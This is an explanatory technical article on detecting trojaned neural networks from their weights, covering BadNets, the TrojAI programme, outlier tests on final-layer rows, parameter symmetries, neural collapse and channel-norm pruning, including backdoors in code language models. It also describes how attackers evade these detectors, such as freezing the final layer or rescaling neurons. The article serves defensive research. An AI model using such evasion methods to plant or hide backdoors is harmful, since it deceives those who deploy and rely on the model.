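# Detecting trojaned neural networks from weight statistics, spectra and topology

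## Trojaned networks and what their parameters can show

A trojan, or backdoor, is hidden behaviour that someone has built into a neural network and that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, the trigger. On other inputs, the network performs about as well as a clean network, one trained without a deliberate trojan. Trojan detection means checking a network for such behaviour before anyone relies on it. One family of detectors does this without running the network, by computing simple quantities from its parameters, the numbers set by training, and looking for values that would be unusual in a clean network. It is difficult to tell whether an unusual value comes from the trojan or from the way researchers made their test networks.

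### A sticker on a stop sign

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) gave the standard example. They trained a network to find American traffic signs in photographs and classify them as stop signs, speed limits or warnings. The trigger was a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note, and the target class, the label that the trigger forces, was "speed limit". To insert the trojan, they poisoned the training data by copying stop-sign images, pasting the square onto each copy and changing its label to "speed limit". They then trained the network on the originals and copies together. Training adjusts the parameters until the network's answers match the labels, and a single set of parameters can match both groups if the network recognizes stop signs normally but the yellow square overrides the other evidence in the image.

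The finished network classified 90.3% of stop signs bearing the square as speed limits (its attack success rate). Its average accuracy on clean images was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a network trained without the trojan, so a customer testing it on ordinary photographs would have had no reason to reject it. The trojan also worked outside the dataset. The researchers stuck a Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network labelled the picture a speed limit with 95% confidence. In their traffic-sign networks, they found groups of neurons that became active only when the trigger was present. Training had encoded trigger recognition in the weights, which is the reason to look for trojans there.

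A buyer often has little besides the weights. Gu and colleagues describe customers who pay someone else to train a network, and others who download a finished one and adapt it to a new task. Adapting a network does not reliably remove a trojan. After Gu and colleagues retrained part of a trojaned network on clean images of Swedish signs, its accuracy was 74.9% on clean signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger. The supplier usually keeps the training data, and even a customer who provided the original images would not see the poisoned copies that a dishonest trainer added. Only the attacker knows the trigger, which can take many forms. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the US detection programme TrojAI, describes triggers that include coloured polygons, photographic filters over a whole image, phrases in a text and patterns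 of obstacles in a simulated world. Trigger inversion, which the report calls arguably the programme's most successful approach, searches for an input pattern that acts as a trigger, a step that weight-based tests skip.

### From weights to features

Each layer of a simple network multiplies a list of numbers by a weight matrix, adds a constant (the bias) to each result and applies a non-linear function. A common choice is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Each row of the matrix holds the incoming weights of one neuron. The final layer of a classifier has one row for each class, and the network chooses the class whose row gives the highest score.

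A toy sign classifier with two inputs, two hidden ReLU neurons, three classes and no biases is enough to show the measurements:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad B=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\3&0\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Here $A$ is the hidden layer and $B$ is the final layer, whose rows correspond to "stop", "speed limit" and "warning". The input $(1,1)$ produces hidden values $(3,3)$ and scores of 0, 9 and 0, so the network classifies the input as "speed limit".

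A weight feature is a number that a fixed formula computes from such matrices. The mean of $A$ is 1.5. Its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, is $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.16. The three rows of $B$ have averages of 0, 1.5 and 0. Singular values measure how much a matrix stretches vectors in certain directions. $A$ stretches $(1,1)$ by a factor of 3 and leaves the length of $(1,-1)$ unchanged, so its singular values are 3 and 1. Sorted from largest to smallest, the singular values form the spectrum of the matrix. Their squares add up to the square of the Frobenius norm, here $9+1=10$, so the spectrum shows how a layer's squared norm is divided among directions.

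The method in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) also uses singular values, but it computes them from the activations that training examples produce inside a network and does not examine the weights. It uses these values to find and delete poisoned examples, so it needs the training data.

### Testing one network, or learning from many

Some detectors examine a single network and check whether one part of it stands out from the rest. Fields, Samragh and colleagues (2021), in *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights*, average the weights in each row of the final layer and test whether the highest average is an outlier. In the toy classifier, the outlier would be the row for "speed limit". The threshold comes from a standard statistical table, so the user needs no other networks, no data and very little computing power. The test relies on the strong assumption that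 a trojan makes its target class look different from the other classes of the same network.

Single-network tests have now been applied to language models too. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a statistic that ranks the words and word fragments in a model's vocabulary without running the model. The top-ranked candidate was part of the trigger phrase for all 14 ordinary trojans. The test failed in all 16 cases where the attacker adapted to it, and adapting did not make the trojans less effective.

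The alternative is to collect many networks, label each one clean or trojaned, and train a classifier to tell the groups apart. *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis* (2019) did this with the networks' outputs on chosen inputs. Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, used the weights themselves. In one collection of image classifiers, the average weight norms of clean and trojaned networks overlapped so much that a threshold on them did no better than chance, although trojaned networks might be expected to have larger norms because they must react strongly to a small trigger. When Huster and colleagues instead gave a classifier the separate norm of every weight array in each network, it labelled 64% of unseen networks correctly. It relied on a pattern across layers that no theory at the time would have predicted.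 Learning from labelled examples made this possible, but it is also a weakness, because a classifier will use any difference between the two groups, including one caused by how the networks were produced.

Much of the evidence on large labelled collections comes from TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. IARPA's *TrojAI* page dates the call for proposals to 2 May 2019. Work began in 2020, and a second phase from 2022 added further kinds of network and research on removing trojans. The programme ran in rounds, most of them built around one kind of task. In a typical round, the organisers made a collection of networks and divided it into three sets. They published the training set with its labels. They kept the test set on servers at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, where teams could submit a detector about every twelve hours.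 They withheld a holdout set to check whether repeated submissions had fitted a detector to the test set. Reese and colleagues count 19,264 networks made for the programme, about half of them trojaned. The sets shrank as the networks grew, from 288 training networks in an image round of September 2022 to 12 in a language-model round of April 2024.

TrojAI scored detectors mainly by AUC and cross-entropy. AUC is the probability that a detector gives a random trojaned network a higher score than a random clean one, so 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. It depends only on the order of the scores. Cross-entropy measures how accurate the probabilities themselves are. If a detector gives a network probability $p$ of being trojaned, the penalty is $-\ln p$ when the network is trojaned and $-\ln(1-p)$ when it is clean, averaged over all the networks. A detector that always answers 0.5 has a cross-entropy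 of 0.69, while answering 0.99 for a clean network adds a penalty of 4.6 for that network.

AUC and cross-entropy can disagree badly. Suppose a detector assigns a trojan probability of 0.99 to every trojaned network and 0.90 to every clean one. Its AUC is 1.0 because it ranks the networks perfectly, but its cross-entropy on an evenly mixed set is about 1.16, far worse than the 0.69 it would get by always outputting 0.5. TrojAI began with cross-entropy as its main measure. Teams spent much of their effort adjusting their probabilities, often by capping them to avoid the worst penalties, and the programme eventually switched to AUC.

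Neither number measures what share of alarms would be false in practice, where trojans are presumably much rarer than in a collection that is half trojaned. If one network in a thousand carried a trojan, a detector that catches 90% of trojaned networks and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones would be right in fewer than one in a hundred of its alarms, although those rates look respectable in a competition.

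### Same behaviour, different weights

Networks with different weights can compute exactly the same function. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys the weight changes that leave a network's function unchanged, and two of them matter for every feature computed from weights.

One is neuron permutation. Two neurons in a hidden layer can be swapped without changing the network's output, as long as their connections move with them. In the toy classifier, this means swapping two rows of $A$ and the matching columns of $B$. A layer of $n$ neurons has $n!$ possible orders, as *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) notes in its worked example. For the 512-neuron layer in a digit classifier that Gu and colleagues also attacked, $n!$ has 1,167 digits. Training from a random start is as likely to arrive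 at one order as another, so the seventeenth weight of one network need not correspond to the seventeenth weight of the next. A classifier that compares networks' weights position by position is therefore partly comparing noise. An attacker can also reorder the neurons on purpose.

The other is rescaling. For any positive number $c$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(cz)=c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$. It follows, as *Path-SGD* (2015) points out, that one can multiply a neuron's incoming weights by $c$ and divide its outgoing weights by $c$ without changing the network's function (a bias counts as an incoming weight). With $c=10$ for the first hidden neuron, the toy classifier becomes

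$$A'=\begin{pmatrix}20&10\\1&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad B'=\begin{pmatrix}0.1&-1\\0.3&0\\-0.1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The input $(1,1)$ now gives hidden values $(30,3)$, and the scores are still 0, 9 and 0, but the features are very different. The Frobenius norm of the hidden layer has risen from 3.2 to 22.5, and its singular values have gone from 3 and 1 to about 22.4 and 1.3. The row averages of the final layer have gone from 0, 1.5 and 0 to −0.45, 0.15 and 0.45. The highest average now belongs to "warning", so comparing averages would identify the wrong class.

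Rescaling does not change the product of the weights along a path from input to output, and *Path-conditioned training* (2026) builds a training method on this fact. The path from the first input through the first hidden neuron to "speed limit" gives $2\times3=6$ before rescaling and $20\times0.3=6$ after it. Reordering the neurons changes only the order of the paths, so sorting the products, or summing them over the hidden neurons, removes the effect of reordering too.

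| Feature | After reordering hidden neurons | After rescaling one ReLU neuron |
|---|---|---|
| A single weight at a fixed position | Changes | Changes |
| Mean, norm or sorted list of a matrix's weights | Same | Changes |
| Singular values of a matrix | Same | Change |
| Average of a final-layer row | Same | Changes |
| Path products, sorted or summed over hidden neurons | Same | Same |

Reordering neurons therefore doesn't change most of the features that detectors use, but rescaling them does. Huster and colleagues divide each weight array by its standard deviation, which removes a scale that all its neurons share but leaves differences of scale between neurons. *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (2026) normalises the parameters before comparing networks, to remove the scale of individual neurons. How much rescaling matters depends on who made the network. Ordinary training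 can leave a layer's neurons in any order, but it usually starts them at similar scales, so norms remain roughly comparable between networks made by the same recipe. An attacker can rescale the neurons after training without changing the network's outputs.

Some common components allow further changes to the weights that leave the output unchanged. Batch normalisation standardises a neuron's input over a batch of examples, so the scale of the neuron's incoming weights has no effect on the output and needs no compensation in the next layer. Softmax, which turns final scores into probabilities, gives the same result when the same amount is added to every score. One can therefore add the same row of numbers to every row of the final layer without changing the probabilities. This does not affect the test of Fields and colleagues, which uses only the differences between row averages, because all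 the averages shift by the same amount.

### Training from scratch and fine-tuning

A weight's position carries information when networks share an origin. Training from scratch starts with random weights, and each run ends in a different region of weight space, with its own neuron order. Fine-tuning trains a copy of an existing network a little further. Reese and colleagues report that the weights of TrojAI's fine-tuned networks moved only slightly, which made trojans easier for weight-based methods to find. Neurons mostly keep their places, so if the starting network is available and clean, a detector can subtract its weights to isolate the changes fine-tuning made, including any trojan.

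Huster and colleagues observe that, for a purely linear classifier, subtracting the same reference from every network only shifts the axes and cannot make two inseparable groups separable. They found subtraction most useful together with normalisation, which puts the small remaining differences on a common scale. For networks trained from scratch, they sorted the weights of each array by size. Sorting removes the effect of neuron order but also discards each weight's position, so it greatly improved detection on from-scratch networks and slightly hurt it on fine-tuned ones.

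TrojAI's organisers trained networks from scratch where they could, because random starts produced more varied networks and a harder test. They fine-tuned public networks for object detection and for every large language model round, where training from scratch would have cost too much. A detector's score therefore depends partly on whether that round's networks started from random weights or from a public network. Outside a competition, subtraction helps only a buyer who can identify the starting network and has reason to trust it.

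## Outlier tests on a single network: final-layer weights and channel norms

The row test of Fields and colleagues checks for an outlier among the classes in the final layer. In *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022) check for outliers among the channels of each convolutional layer, where a channel is the output of one learned filter. They flag any channel that could react too strongly to a small change in the image.

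### Why the target row should stand out

The argument for the row test starts with how training changes the final layer. Let $z$ be the list of feature values that the final layer receives for one training example. A step of gradient descent on the usual cross-entropy loss changes the row of class $i$ by

$$\Delta W_i=\eta\,(y_i-\hat y_i)\,z$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, $y_i$ is 1 if the example is labeled as class $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $\hat y_i$ is the network's current probability for class $i$. The average weight in the row therefore changes by $\eta\,(y_i-\hat y_i)\,\bar z$, where $\bar z$ is the average of the features.

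In most image classifiers the features are ReLU outputs, so neither they nor $\bar z$ can be negative. Whether a row's average rises or falls then depends only on the label. Training on a picture of a stop sign raises the average of the "stop" row and lowers the average of every other row. Throughout clean training, each row's average rises on examples of its own class and falls on the rest.

Poisoning breaks this pattern if the trigger has to work on every kind of input. The attacker adds triggered images from every class, such as stop signs and warning signs, all with the target label, so the target row now rises on examples from every class. Fields and colleagues also assume that the original object's features mostly survive in a triggered image, since a small patch covers little of it. The final layer then has to score the target class above "stop" on an image that still looks like a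 stop sign, and do the same for each of the other classes. They conclude that the target row should have a larger average than the others.

This argument is plausible but not a proof. It accounts for how often training pushes the target row upwards, but not how strongly. Training on clean stop signs pushes the same row down on much the same features, and a row that gave high scores to the features of every clean image would ruin the network's normal accuracy. The backdoor must therefore rely largely on the features that the trigger itself activates, and if there are only a few of these, the row average may hardly change. *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (Yu, Yin et al., 2026) adds that training can also favour the target class by raising its bias, which the row average leaves out.

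The argument also depends on conditions that many networks and attacks do not meet. If features can be negative, $\bar z$ can have either sign. If a normalisation step centres the features on zero, $\bar z$ is zero and the row averages do not change, regardless of the labels. If the trigger affects only one source class, as in the stop-sign trojan from *BadNets*, the target row gains from one extra class instead of all of them. Fields and colleagues restrict their claim to triggers that work on every class. In an "all-to-all" attack, where the trigger turns each class into the next one, every row gains about equally and none stands out. An attacker can also shift the row averages by rescaling neurons.

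The argument also does not apply when the final layer was not trained on any triggered examples. This happens when a user downloads a trojaned feature extractor and trains a new final layer on clean data.

### Dixon's Q-test

To decide whether the highest row average is too high, Fields and colleagues use a test that the statistician Wilfrid Dixon devised for finding a single outlier in a small sample. Sort the row averages as $w_{(1)}\le\dots\le w_{(C)}$, where $C$ is the number of classes, and divide the gap at the top by the full range:

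$$Q=\frac{w_{(C)}-w_{(C-1)}}{w_{(C)}-w_{(1)}}$$

Row sums give the same $Q$ as row averages, because every row has the same number of weights. Suppose a five-class network has row sums of 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 3.0. The top gap is 1.8 and the range is 2.1, so $Q=0.86$. With 1.6 in place of 3.0, the gap is 0.4 and the range is 0.7, so $Q=0.57$. Standard tables give the value that $Q$ must exceed:

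| Number of classes | 90% confidence | 95% confidence | 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.941 | 0.970 | 0.994 |
| 5 | 0.642 | 0.710 | 0.821 |
| 8 | 0.468 | 0.526 | 0.634 |
| 10 | 0.412 | 0.466 | 0.568 |

For five classes, 0.86 passes at every level, so the first network would count as trojaned, with the fifth class as its target. The second network would not, because 0.57 doesn't pass at any level.

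The more familiar rule of flagging anything more than three standard deviations above the mean cannot flag anything in a sample of ten or fewer values, because an extreme value also inflates the standard deviation. The 3.0 in the example is only 1.98 standard deviations above the mean of its group. Dixon's ratio avoids this problem, but it fails when an attacker trains in two trojans with different targets, because the two raised rows mask each other. For example, row sums of 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 3.0 and 3.1 give $Q=0.05$.

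The test is meaningless with two classes, because the gap equals the range and $Q$ is always 1. With three classes, the top row must be extremely far from the other two to count as an outlier.

The confidence levels assume that the row averages of a clean network behave like independent draws from a normal distribution, which training does not guarantee. Reese and colleagues note that the natural variation in final-layer weights differs between architectures and datasets, and suggest setting the threshold from a large set of clean and trojaned networks. That is sensible, but the test then requires more than the single network being tested.

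### The first results

Fields and colleagues ran their main evaluation on 174 trojaned and 502 clean networks from the TrojAI programme. The architectures included ResNet, DenseNet, GoogLeNet, MobileNet and VGG. For the trojaned networks, the poisoned share of the training data ranged from 2% to 50%, and the triggers were polygons or Instagram-style filters.

For polygons, a threshold of $Q=0.38$ missed 2% of the trojaned networks and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the clean ones. A stricter threshold of 0.49 cut the false alarms to 1% but missed 8%. Filters were harder to detect, and the paper reports their results inconsistently. Its text gives a miss rate of 2% at a false-positive rate of 9%, but its table gives 16.3% at the same rate. The table is more believable because 16.3% fits the trend in its other entries, which are 9.3% missed at 24% false positives and 19.7% missed at 4%. The headline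 result of 98% detection with under 4% false positives therefore holds only for polygons. The thresholds were also chosen on the same networks used for scoring, which makes the results look somewhat better than they should.

$Q$ tended to be higher when the attacker had poisoned more of the data, with a correlation of 0.27 for polygons and 0.51 for filters. That fits the argument, since more poisoned examples push the target row upward more often.

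A second experiment used one convolutional architecture and the German traffic-sign dataset GTSRB, which has 43 classes. The researchers trained 20 clean and 40 trojaned networks, with triggers from 2×2 to 12×12 pixels in different corners and between 10% and 50% of the data poisoned. The $Q$ values of the two groups did not overlap. The experiment also gives some evidence that class size alone does not explain the high row in the test networks. Poisoning usually adds examples to the target class, and a larger class might have a higher row. But the clean GTSRB networks had no outlying row, even though one class has 210 training images and another has 2,250. In the trojaned networks, the target row stood out whether the small class or the large one was the target, though the experiment tried only these two targets.

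Fields and colleagues also examined networks released with the TrojanNN attack. This attack starts from a trained network, picks out influential internal neurons, designs a trigger to excite them and retrains part of the network. The target row was a clear outlier in two face-recognition networks and two speech-recognition networks. In the speech networks, the target row's average had risen and all the others had fallen. The update rule would suggest this pattern, because the terms $y_i-\hat y_i$ add up to zero over the classes, so any increase in one row average is offset by a net decrease across the others.

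The test missed the fifth network, an age classifier. Its target row had also risen while the others had fallen, but it had started unusually low, so the rise did not make it stand out from the other classes' rows. A comparison with the clean version would have revealed the change.

### A larger replication, and its dependence on architecture

The most extensive independent test comes from Yu and colleagues, who used the method as a baseline for their own detector. This baseline, "DQ", is based on the largest average weight in the final layer. They retuned its threshold for each combination of dataset and architecture and ran it on 1,350 trojaned and 232 clean image classifiers. It found 57.8% of the trojaned networks and wrongly flagged 15.5% of the clean ones. On small networks that classify handwritten digits, it found 15% of the trojaned ones and flagged 45% of the clean ones, although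 there were only 20 of each.

Results differ widely between architectures, which the averages don't show. The table gives Yu and colleagues' results for eight kinds of patch trigger, the type of trojan on which the row test should work best. Each entry gives the share of trojaned networks detected, followed by the share of clean networks wrongly flagged.

| Architecture | Features before the classifier | CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | GTSRB (43 classes) |
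|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | Never negative | 100% / 10% | 100% / 0% |
| ResNet-18 | Never negative | 97% / 0% | 100% / 10% |
| EfficientNet-B3 | Can be negative | 59% / 10% | 78% / 5% |
| VGG-16 | Never negative | 3% / 0% | 45% / 10% |
| PreactResNet-18 | Can be negative | 0% / 10% | 0% / 10% |

Much of the evidence fits this argument. The test is close to perfect on GoogLeNet and ResNet-18, whose features cannot be negative, but detects nothing on PreactResNet-18, a close relative of ResNet-18 whose features can be negative. Its performance on EfficientNet is in between, perhaps because that network's activation function allows only small negative values. Yu and colleagues report that the baseline also failed on vision transformers, which normalise their features before the final layer.

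VGG-16 is an exception, because the test misses most of its trojans even though its features are non-negative. This may be because a standard VGG network ends in several fully connected layers instead of one. The earlier of these layers can turn a triggered stop sign into something that already resembles the target class, leaving no conflict to resolve in the final layer. Results from the TrojanNN speech networks support this explanation. When the attack worked through neurons close to the output, retraining changed only the last few layers, and the target row rose almost twice as much as when the attack worked through an earlier convolutional layer.

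The baseline's detection rate also depends on how the attacker installs the trojan. The attack DFBA edits the weights of a clean network along one path from input to output, which takes about 11 milliseconds. The baseline found all 32 of the ResNet-18 networks that Yu and colleagues altered in this way, but only 1 of the 32 VGG-16 networks. DFBA involves no training, so the argument from gradient steps cannot explain the successes. Presumably the edit itself put a large positive weight in the target row of the ResNets. The baseline also found 43 of 44 networks attacked with Adaptive-patch, which is designed to make triggered and clean inputs look alike inside the network. It found only 6 of 44 networks attacked with LOTUS, which divides the poisoned examples into groups and gives each group its own trigger.

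The results clearly supported the prediction about separately trained final layers. Yu and colleagues trained new classifiers on top of trojaned feature extractors, and the baseline detected 3 of these 120 networks. The poisoning rate made less difference. Across three sizes of ResNet, the test detected 32 of 48 trojaned networks at a poisoning rate of 1% and 43 of 48 at 10%, and it flagged 9 of 60 clean networks.

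No row should stand out in an all-to-all attack, so Yu and colleagues instead compared a network's whole list of row averages with the typical list for clean networks of the same kind. This detected 550 of 700 trojaned networks but also flagged 66 of 210 clean ones. It requires clean networks for comparison, which a single-network test was supposed to avoid.

Their own detector, HTell, is related to the row test. It feeds random vectors into the last block of the network and checks whether one class receives an unusual share of the probability. If the last block is a single linear layer and the random values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average score of a class is half its row sum, plus its bias. HTell therefore measures something like the row sum, but also includes the biases and any earlier fully connected layers. Where features can be negative, it draws the random values from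 a normal distribution centred on zero. It found 99.0% of 4,850 trojaned networks and flagged 2.1% of 426 clean ones. They chose its settings for each architecture using 85 clean and 485 trojaned networks, all from the same training software as most of the test networks. The result shows that the last block of these networks usually contained a usable signal, but it is weaker evidence about networks that somebody else trained.

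For vision transformers, *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026) describes a different outlier test, based on the idea that a trojan may create a shortcut between an early layer and the output. The test multiplies each class's final-layer row by the output weights of the first few layers, adds up the entries that exceed a threshold, and checks whether the top class is far ahead of the second. It easily identified trojans triggered by slight warping of the image (WaNet) or slight changes to its colours (BPP). A third subtle attack was borderline, and the test failed on patch triggers such as TrojanNN's. The paper suggests that this is because a network can recognise a subtle, image-wide disturbance separately in each small piece of the image, and so at an early layer, whereas recognising a patch depends on position. These results are nearly the reverse of the row test's, which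 did best on patches.

### Attackers who know about the test

Fields and colleagues tried to defeat their own method by adding a term to the training loss that penalised the gap between the target row's average and the whole layer's average. They trained ten networks on GTSRB at each of several penalty strengths. The penalty removed the outlier, while accuracy on clean images fell from 97.6% to 95.8% and the attack success rate from 99.1% to 98.3%. It also created a new pattern in the target row by moving a large group of weights to nearly the same small negative value.

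An attacker can evade these tests more easily by training a clean network, freezing its final layer and training the trojan into the earlier layers only. Yu and colleagues did this with ten attacks and seven architectures. Clean accuracy fell by 0.2 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 0.9 on GTSRB, while the attack success rate rose by about half a point on each. HTell's detection rate dropped to 10.7% and 5.0%. They give no separate figure for the row test, but no statistic computed from the final layer alone can reveal the trojan, because that layer is identical to a clean network's. When Yu and colleagues fed HTell's random vectors in one block earlier, detection recovered to about 90%, so the trojan was still detectable from the weights before the final layer.

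### Language models of code

Hussain, Rabin and Alipour (2024), in *On Trojan Signatures in Large Language Models of Code*, looked for the same signature in models trained to decide whether a piece of code is vulnerable or whether two pieces do the same thing. The trigger was either a line of code that has no effect or a renamed variable, and it caused the model to call vulnerable code safe or unrelated pieces equivalent. The researchers fine-tuned nine pretrained models, including versions of CodeBERT and CodeT5, on data that was 2–5% poisoned. This produced 27 trojaned models, and in most of them the trigger worked more than 80% of the time.

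For each model, they plotted the distribution of the final-layer weights for the two classes. If the signature carried over, the target class's curve would lie to the right of the other. The curves lay on top of each other in every case. Hussain and colleagues then made the conditions more favourable by freezing the pretrained weights and training only the classifier, so that only the classifier could learn the trojan. With renamed variables as the trigger, the attack still succeeded 61–74% of the time, but the target class's weights showed no clear shift. With the added line of code, the attack succeeded only 10–25% of the time, so those four models provide little evidence.

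Hussain and colleagues suggest that large models may spread a trojan over more weights, or that triggers in code need smaller changes than triggers in images, but they did not test either idea. A simpler possible explanation is that these models are transformers, which usually pass features of both signs to the classifier, so the first step of the row argument probably does not hold. Both tasks also have only two classes. Dixon's test cannot run on two rows, and they judged the plots by eye. Even a visible shift would have been hard to interpret without a third row to show how much two rows normally differ. The result is good evidence that the signature does not carry over to classifiers of this kind. It is weaker evidence for their broader conclusion that trojans in code models are hard to detect from weights, since they examined only one statistic of one layer.

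### Neural collapse

*Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (Gu, Javidi and colleagues, 2024) studies how trojans affect the geometry of the final layer. Three of the five researchers behind the row test also worked on this later study. Neural collapse is a pattern that appears when training continues after a network has stopped making mistakes on its training data. The features of all examples in a class converge towards a single point. The vectors to these points from their common centre become equal in length, and the angle between every pair becomes the same, with cosine $-1/(K-1)$ for $K$ classes. The rows of the final layer settle into the same arrangement. With three classes, the rows point to the corners of an equilateral triangle.

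A trojan treats one class differently from the rest, so the researchers expected it to disturb the symmetry. They measured how much the lengths of the rows varied (the standard deviation divided by the mean). On CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 classes, the figure was 0.009 for a clean network, 0.017 with 1% of the data poisoned and 0.053 with 5%. On GTSRB it rose from 0.18 in the clean network to 0.28 with 20% poisoned. Some other measures hardly changed. For example, the angles between the rows on CIFAR-100 were practically the same with and without a trojan.

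The lengths varied because the target row was consistently shorter than the others. This is compatible with what Fields and colleagues found, because they measured a row's average weight, which can be high even when the row is short. For example, the row $(2,-2)$ has an average of 0 and a length of 2.8, while the row $(1,1)$ has an average of 1 and half the length. A target row can have mostly small positive weights, as Fields and colleagues saw in some of their networks. But a short target row does count against the idea that a trojan produces large weights in the final layer.

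These results have two weaknesses as evidence for a detector. First, the baseline varies too much between datasets for a single threshold to work. The clean GTSRB network was more than three times as uneven as the CIFAR-100 network with 5% of its data poisoned. Second, the poisoning also changed the class sizes, because Gu, Javidi and colleagues moved images from every other class into the target class. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images in each class, so at a poisoning rate of 5% the target class grows to about 2,975 images while the others shrink to 475. The published comparison is with networks trained on the original classes, and uneven class sizes alone may disturb the symmetry. The high figure for the clean GTSRB network, whose classes are naturally uneven, is consistent with this. Training a clean network with one class enlarged to the same extent would show whether class size has this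 effect.

The researchers left detection to future work and used the idea to remove trojans. They overwrote the final layer with a random symmetrical arrangement, froze it and retrained the rest on a little clean data. In a standard test on CIFAR-10, the attack success rate fell from 95% to about 3%. They also tested an attacker who fixes a symmetrical final layer before training the trojan. That trojan still worked on 91% of triggered inputs, so trojans often produce an uneven final layer but don't require one.

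### Channels that react too strongly

Zheng and colleagues look for the trojan inside the network instead of at its output. A trigger is a small change to the image that has a large effect on the output, so some channel in the network should be unusually sensitive to small changes. The standard measure of sensitivity is the Lipschitz constant, the smallest number $L$ for which a function $g$ satisfies $\lVert g(x)-g(x')\rVert\le L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert$ for all $x$ and $x'$. If $L$ is 10, a change of size 1 in the input changes the output by at most 10.

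Computing this constant exactly is hard for a deep network, but a bound is easy. A layer with weight matrix $W$ can stretch the difference between two inputs by at most its largest singular value, $\sigma(W)$. A ReLU never increases the difference. The channel itself, with weights $w_k$, multiplies it by at most the length of $w_k$. For channel $k$ of layer $l$, this gives

$$\lVert F_k^{(l)}\rVert_{\mathrm{Lip}}\;\le\;\lVert w_k^{(l)}\rVert\,\prod_{i=1}^{l-1}\sigma\big(W^{(i)}\big)$$

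In the toy sign classifier, the largest singular value of the hidden layer is 3, and the final-layer rows for "stop", "speed limit" and "warning" have lengths 1.41, 3 and 1.41. Multiplying each length by 3 gives bounds of 4.2, 9 and 4.2. The true constant for "speed limit" is only about 6.7, because the direction that the hidden layer stretches most is not the direction that row responds to most.

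All channels in a layer share the product over the earlier layers, so ranking them only requires the first factor. Zheng and colleagues first merge any batch normalisation into the weights. For each convolutional channel, they arrange the filter's weights in a matrix with one row per input channel and take its largest singular value. They compute the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$ of these values within each layer and flag every channel above $\mu+u\,s$. They set $u$ to 3 for CIFAR-10 and 5 for Tiny ImageNet, a larger dataset with 200 classes. A rule based on standard deviations makes sense here because a layer can have hundreds of channels, whereas ten final-layer rows would be too few.

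The method tries to remove trojans by setting the weights of the flagged channels to zero, without first deciding whether the network has a trojan. Across seven attacks on ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, this cut the average attack success rate from 98.7% to 2.8%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 94.0% to 93.4%. On Tiny ImageNet, the attack success rate fell from 97.5% to 1.9% and accuracy from 63.4% to 62.4%. The method used no images and took about three seconds on an ordinary processor. The best of the four rival methods on CIFAR-10 used 500 clean images and left a success rate of 4.3%. The hardest attack to remove, which generates a different trigger for each image, still succeeded about 9–10% of the time on both datasets.

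These results are also evidence about where trojans reside. Zheng and colleagues measured how much adding the trigger to test images changed each channel's output in a trojaned ResNet-18. Most of the channels with extreme changes also had unusually high bounds. They made this measurement on only one network, and a defender could not repeat it without knowing the trigger. The removal results are broader. Zeroing a handful of channels disabled trojans that used patches, blended images and warping, and left normal accuracy almost intact, so these trojans must have depended on at least some of the zeroed channels.

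Zheng and colleagues report no test on clean networks, so it is unclear whether high channel norms can reveal that a network has a trojan. Some channels will exceed the threshold in any network. If the values in a layer of 512 channels followed a normal distribution, an average of about 0.7 channels would lie more than three standard deviations above the mean by chance, and a ResNet-18 has several such layers and many smaller ones. The best threshold also depends on the architecture. For VGG-16 it was about nine standard deviations, which did not work for the other networks. Values of 3 to 4 gave acceptable results on most of those. Building a detector would require knowing how many channels exceed the threshold in clean networks of the same design. The detector would also have to handle rescaled neurons.

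The channel results help to explain why Huster and colleagues could not separate clean from trojaned networks by their average layer norms. In a layer of 512 channels, each with a norm of 1, tripling one channel's norm makes it an extreme outlier but raises the layer's Frobenius norm by only 0.8%. Ordinary variation between training runs can easily hide such a small increase.

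## Statistics and spectra computed from weight matrices

Each outlier test is based on an assumption about how a trojan changes one feature. A trained detector instead learns from labelled examples, which lets it combine many features.

### The list of features

Reese and colleagues describe two such pipelines from the TrojAI programme, one by a team at the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI) and one by a team from the company Perspecta and Indiana University. Both start with the minimum, maximum, mean and standard deviation of each layer's weights. The ICSI team adds the median, the variance, the skewness (whether one tail of the distribution is longer than the other) and the kurtosis (how heavy the tails are). Kurtosis is the average fourth power of the weights after they are shifted and scaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It is 3 for a normal distribution, and a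 single extreme weight can raise it a lot.

Histograms keep more of the distribution. The Perspecta team computes two for each layer, one of the weights and one of their absolute values. Fields and colleagues designed an attack against their own row test, using a penalty that pushed weights to nearly the same value. A histogram might have exposed this attack, because those weights would show up as a spike.

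The remaining features treat the layer as a matrix. The hidden layer $A$ of the toy sign classifier and a copy with one sign reversed show how they differ:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad C=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\-1&2\end{pmatrix}$$

| Feature | How to compute it | $A$ | $C$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 norm | Sum of the absolute weights | 6 | 6 |
| Frobenius norm | Square root of the sum of squared weights | 3.16 | 3.16 |
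| Singular values | Stretch factors along the principal directions | 3 and 1 | 2.24 and 2.24 |
| Nuclear norm | Sum of the singular values | 4 | 4.47 |
| Condition number | Largest singular value divided by the smallest | 3 | 1 |
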